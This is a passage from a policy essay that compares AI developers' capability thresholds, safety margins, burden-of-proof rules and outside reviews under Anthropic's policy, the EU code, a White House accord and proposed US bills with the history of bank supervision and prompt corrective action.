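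In AI, a margin also lasts for less time as progress speeds up. Anthropic's old policy called for a sixfold margin in effective compute. To explain what doubling the pace means, its current policy uses an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin would last about ten months. If the pace doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the same margin would last about five months. A developer would therefore need a larger margin when progress sped up, which is also when its forecasts would be least reliable.

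The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define tiers of risk and leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that people might get round. These allowances are sensible, but each company proposes its own tiers and margin, so it can still choose ones that its next model will satisfy.

### Who has to be certain

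A rule can also create a margin by making the developer prove that a model is below the threshold. This changes how much testing the developer will want to do.

Suppose a threshold is set at 10, and tests give a model an estimated score of 8 with a standard error of 1.5. Under the rule, the model counts as over the threshold unless the developer is 95 percent confident that it is below. The top of the plausible range is 8 + 1.645 × 1.5, or about 10.5, so the model counts as over. Four times as many independent tests would halve the standard error. If the estimate stayed at 8, the top of the range would fall to about 9.2, and the extra testing would have allowed the developer to show that the model is below the threshold.

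If the rule counts a crossing only when the developer is 95 percent confident that one has occurred, a model with an estimate of 12 counts as below the threshold, because the bottom of its range is about 9.5. Four times as much testing would raise the bottom to 10.8, and the same model would count as having crossed. A developer that dislikes the consequence therefore has a strong incentive to stop at the smaller number of tests.

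This may be the strongest argument for the burden of proof in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which treated a threshold as crossed when there was doubt. The company that could do the most to resolve the doubt therefore bore the consequences of leaving it unresolved.

But the example has a known standard error, and the judgment of a few biologists on a panel does not. A company can understate its uncertainty as easily as it can bias its estimate, by describing mixed evidence as "sufficient" to rule out a crossing. Under strict rules, every model may also end up being treated as a crossing once the easy tests can no longer rule one out. That hardly matters when the consequence is light, such as having to write a report, and Anthropic wrote its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 without having found a crossing. When the consequence is a halt to development, a company would have to stop because of a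 doubt, and few would keep that promise while their rivals continued.

The burden of proof works well with graded steps because doubt alone could trigger the less demanding steps, such as more monitoring or a written risk assessment, while the more demanding ones would require firmer evidence.

### Watching more than one signal

Suppose a firm is over the line by the same distance *g* on two separate measures, either of which can trigger the consequence. It has to distort both, at 2*g*² each, so it does this only while 4*g*² is less than 18. The largest gap it closes falls from 3 to about 2.1, or to about 1.7 with three measures.

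False alarms become more common when any one of several measures can trigger the consequence. If each measure wrongly flags a safe firm 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, two measures will flag it almost 10 percent of the time and three about 14 percent. Requiring every measure to agree avoids the extra false alarms, but then a firm can escape the consequence by manipulating only the easiest measure.

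The 1991 banking law that created Prompt Corrective Action also told regulators to set numerical standards for banks' asset quality and earnings. In 1994 Congress dropped the numerical requirement and let regulators issue guidelines instead. GAO later concluded that this left regulators with about as much discretion as they had before 1991, and that they seldom used the power.

In the 1990s, regulators also tried to make their capital measures reflect how concentrated a bank's lending was. They couldn't find a reliable way to measure concentration and left it to examiners to assess.

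The 2008 crisis revived the idea. In GAO's survey, 23 of the 29 participants wanted to change the rule in some way, and 26 of the 28 who answered the question thought a trigger based on asset quality would improve it. GAO recommended that regulators consider such triggers. The FDIC replied that these triggers seemed to carry a "greater risk of unintended consequences" and needed more study. GAO found the basis for this worry unclear.

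Market prices were another candidate, since a bank can't inflate them as easily as its own estimate of a loan's value. One option in the survey was to change the accounting rules behind the capital ratio, for example by valuing more assets at market prices. This option tied for fourth place, and the Federal Reserve said it showed promise. But prices may fall too far in a panic, which would push sound banks across the threshold at the same time.

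A separate law from 2010 required the Federal Reserve to write a rule for earlier intervention at large financial firms, to take effect in January 2012. The Federal Reserve still hadn't finished it when GAO reported in November 2024. Officials said that other rules served much of the same purpose, but admitted that some substantive parts were missing.

A trigger based on growth or funding could have forced supervisors to act on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank while the banks' capital still looked fine. Between 2019 and 2021, Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198 percent and Signature's by 134 percent, compared with a median of 33 percent among 19 similar banks, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023). Both banks also depended heavily on uninsured deposits, which customers are quick to withdraw.

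A new trigger might also have caught some well-run banks that were growing quickly. That objection is real, but it doesn't explain three decades of delay very well, since the trigger's consequence could be mild. A simpler explanation is that a compulsory trigger takes discretion away from the people GAO was asking to adopt it. In March 2024, GAO's *Bank Supervision* took the matter to Congress instead. Congress had not acted on it by February 2026.

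AI developers already collect many signals, but they weigh them together after seeing the results. OpenAI's "holistic judgment" and Anthropic's finding on new biological weapons are examples. If any one signal had been enough to trigger Anthropic's threshold, the crop exercise might have triggered it, probably as a false alarm. But weighing signals without fixed rules gives the company the most room to discount whichever result it likes least.

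A reasonable compromise would be to let any one signal trigger a small response. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have alarm scores that prompt a closer look, but their own staff conduct it. If an outside evaluator did so instead, a false alarm would waste a few weeks of the evaluator's time, but the company couldn't dismiss a real one in private.

### Who chooses the outside judge

Anthropic's policy recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" for the safety of its models, and says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Anthropic's own rules for outside review are weaker than this recommendation.

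Under version 3.4, Anthropic selects the reviewers, and its oversight trust must approve them. Reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead and must have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there. A group whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies doesn't qualify.

The reviewers get a nearly complete copy of a Risk Report. Anthropic may redact it only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and it expects to answer their follow-up questions. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable and whether any of them hide the grounds for a disagreement. They can't reveal confidential material, but Anthropic promises not to restrict their criticism in any other way.

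Those are good terms for a reviewer, but the review starts late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to its board, by which time its leaders have normally approved it. The company says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board sees the report. Even then, a critical review wouldn't overturn the finding.

The rule for when an outside review becomes compulsory is also circular. A review can be required only for a report on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic itself has found to be over the AI research threshold, so the requirement can't check a decision not to declare a crossing. In August 2026, when Anthropic's estimate was just below 2, the policy didn't require a review, but METR did one because Anthropic let it. The trust can now ask for a review at any time, which closes this gap if the trust is willing to use the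 power.

Anthropic declared a crossing in November, so its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, should be the first to trigger the compulsory review if it is heavily redacted.

The White House has arranged for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, and the companies have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that disagreed with its auditor could hire another one or stop using one.

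A coalition of advocacy groups complained about this in a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition argues that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asks for compulsory, independent audits, with the government setting the standards.

### What the laws and bills would change

Existing laws mostly require disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to hire any. New York's law creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks.

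The EU code goes further on paper. A company that signs it agrees to have qualified outsiders evaluate its riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company searches for evaluators and can't find any. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a company that searched half-heartedly could use it too.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in the US Congress that would give the government power to block dangerous models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

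| Arrangement | Who examines the model | Who could block it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Reviewers whom Anthropic selects and its trust approves | Anthropic | In force |
| White House accord | Auditors whom the companies hire | Nobody, under the accord itself | Nonbinding |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve each advanced model before release | Bill |
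| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, and an outside judge needs a standard to judge against. If a verification organisation can only check a model against the developer's own framework, the developer still sets the threshold.

The original July version of the bill based its requirements on the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Banks cluster just below size thresholds like this. The largest AI companies are too big to escape the rules by shrinking, but a smaller company might stay just under the limit, or a large one might move its riskiest work to a separate firm if the final text allowed it.

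The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get a licence before releasing a model, so a favourable finding of its own would not be enough. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), by the Act's sponsor, had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and wanted to require every company to have them. Licensing would create a cliff edge as steep as any in banking, because a small difference in the evidence would decide whether a company could sell its product. The pressure would move from the company's own staff to the licensing office and the organisations that supply it with evidence.

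The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards. The Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. A company that expects to pay for the damage a dangerous model causes has less to gain from shading the test results in favour of release.

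The draft would also let the regulator require limits on how fast a company's models improve. A developer would then have a reason to understate its pace, and the Anthropic dispute shows how debatable that figure is.

Hashim and colleagues think time is the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most measures would take 18 months to come into effect. At the rate Anthropic updated Mythos in 2026, it would release about seven more versions before the main rules applied.

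### Avoiding the conditions that made bank supervisors lenient

Bank supervisors were outside judges with legal powers, and they still let weak banks pass. Graded steps, safety margins and outside judges for AI could fail in the same way.

One was that supervisors got nearly as much blame for closing a bank today as for letting it fail later. In the earlier example, a later failure tripled the insurance fund's loss but raised the supervisor's blame only from 5 to 6. If the blame tripled too, to 15, waiting would suit the supervisor only when

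15 × (1 − *p*) < 5,

so when *p* is above two-thirds. That is also the point at which waiting saves the fund money.

A rule can discourage outside judges from being lenient by requiring them to put dated estimates in writing and by requiring a published review when something goes wrong. Inspectors general publish such reviews after costly bank failures. METR's published assessment of Anthropic has some of the same effect, since anyone can compare it with later scores. These measures would work less well for a finding on biological weapons, because the failure that would expose a lenient judge may never happen or may never be traced to a model.

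Supervisors also had vague instructions about when to act. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco downgraded Silicon Valley Bank in June 2022 and started work on an enforcement action in August, but hadn't finished it when Silicon Valley Bank failed seven months later. GAO found that the Federal Reserve's procedures often lacked measurable criteria for stepping up its response, which could have contributed to the delay. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still evaluating those procedures. An AI regulator that could block a model but had no stated standard for doing so would be in a similar position.

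Some managers also overruled their staff. The best-known examples are at IndyMac and several other thrifts, but the practice continued after them. In November 2024 GAO published a second report on supervision, also titled *Bank Supervision*, for which it interviewed 109 examiners. Some at the FDIC complained that managers had changed their conclusions without consulting them. GAO recommended that the whole team meet to discuss any substantive change and record disagreements. The FDIC generally agreed, but it rejected GAO's proposal to consider moving the managers of large-bank cases to new banks every few years so that they wouldn't get too close to the banks.

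Anthropic's rules deal with part of this, because outside reviewers publish their own disagreements and the company can't edit them out. The bills would need a similar protection inside the new regulator. An evaluator's written opinion that a model has crossed a threshold should stay on the record even if the Secretary lets the model through.

Bank supervisors also had problems with money and staffing. The FDIC said that shortages in its New York office had left some reviews of Signature late or unfinished, according to JD Supra. There are far fewer experts in AI evaluation than in bank supervision, and the companies being evaluated can pay them more than governments can. METR had the equivalent of two and a half people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Placing government evaluators inside every leading company would take many more people, and they would need enough technical knowledge to notice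 a weak test.

Dependence on the industry is harder to remove. Under the White House accord, the companies hire the auditors, so an auditor that reports bad news may not get the next contract. Anthropic excludes only reviewers that depend "entirely" on it and similar companies. METR takes no payment, but it needs the companies' permission for access, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful. A law could reduce this pressure by giving evaluators a right of access, having a public body choose them, and funding them through a levy on the whole industry.

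A levy wouldn't help if the government itself didn't want bad news. The studies by Brown and Dinç and by Agarwal and colleagues both found more leniency towards banks in bad times. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced models, so if several of them reached a threshold at about the same time, blocking them all would stop much of a national industry. If the regulator blocked only one, it would be accused of favouring that company's rivals.

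Outside judges can also be too strict. Anthropic would probably say this about the export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026. Developers who expect strict responses may test less or share less with the judge. Graded steps would help as well, because an official who can order a small fix or a short delay doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and shutting a product down.
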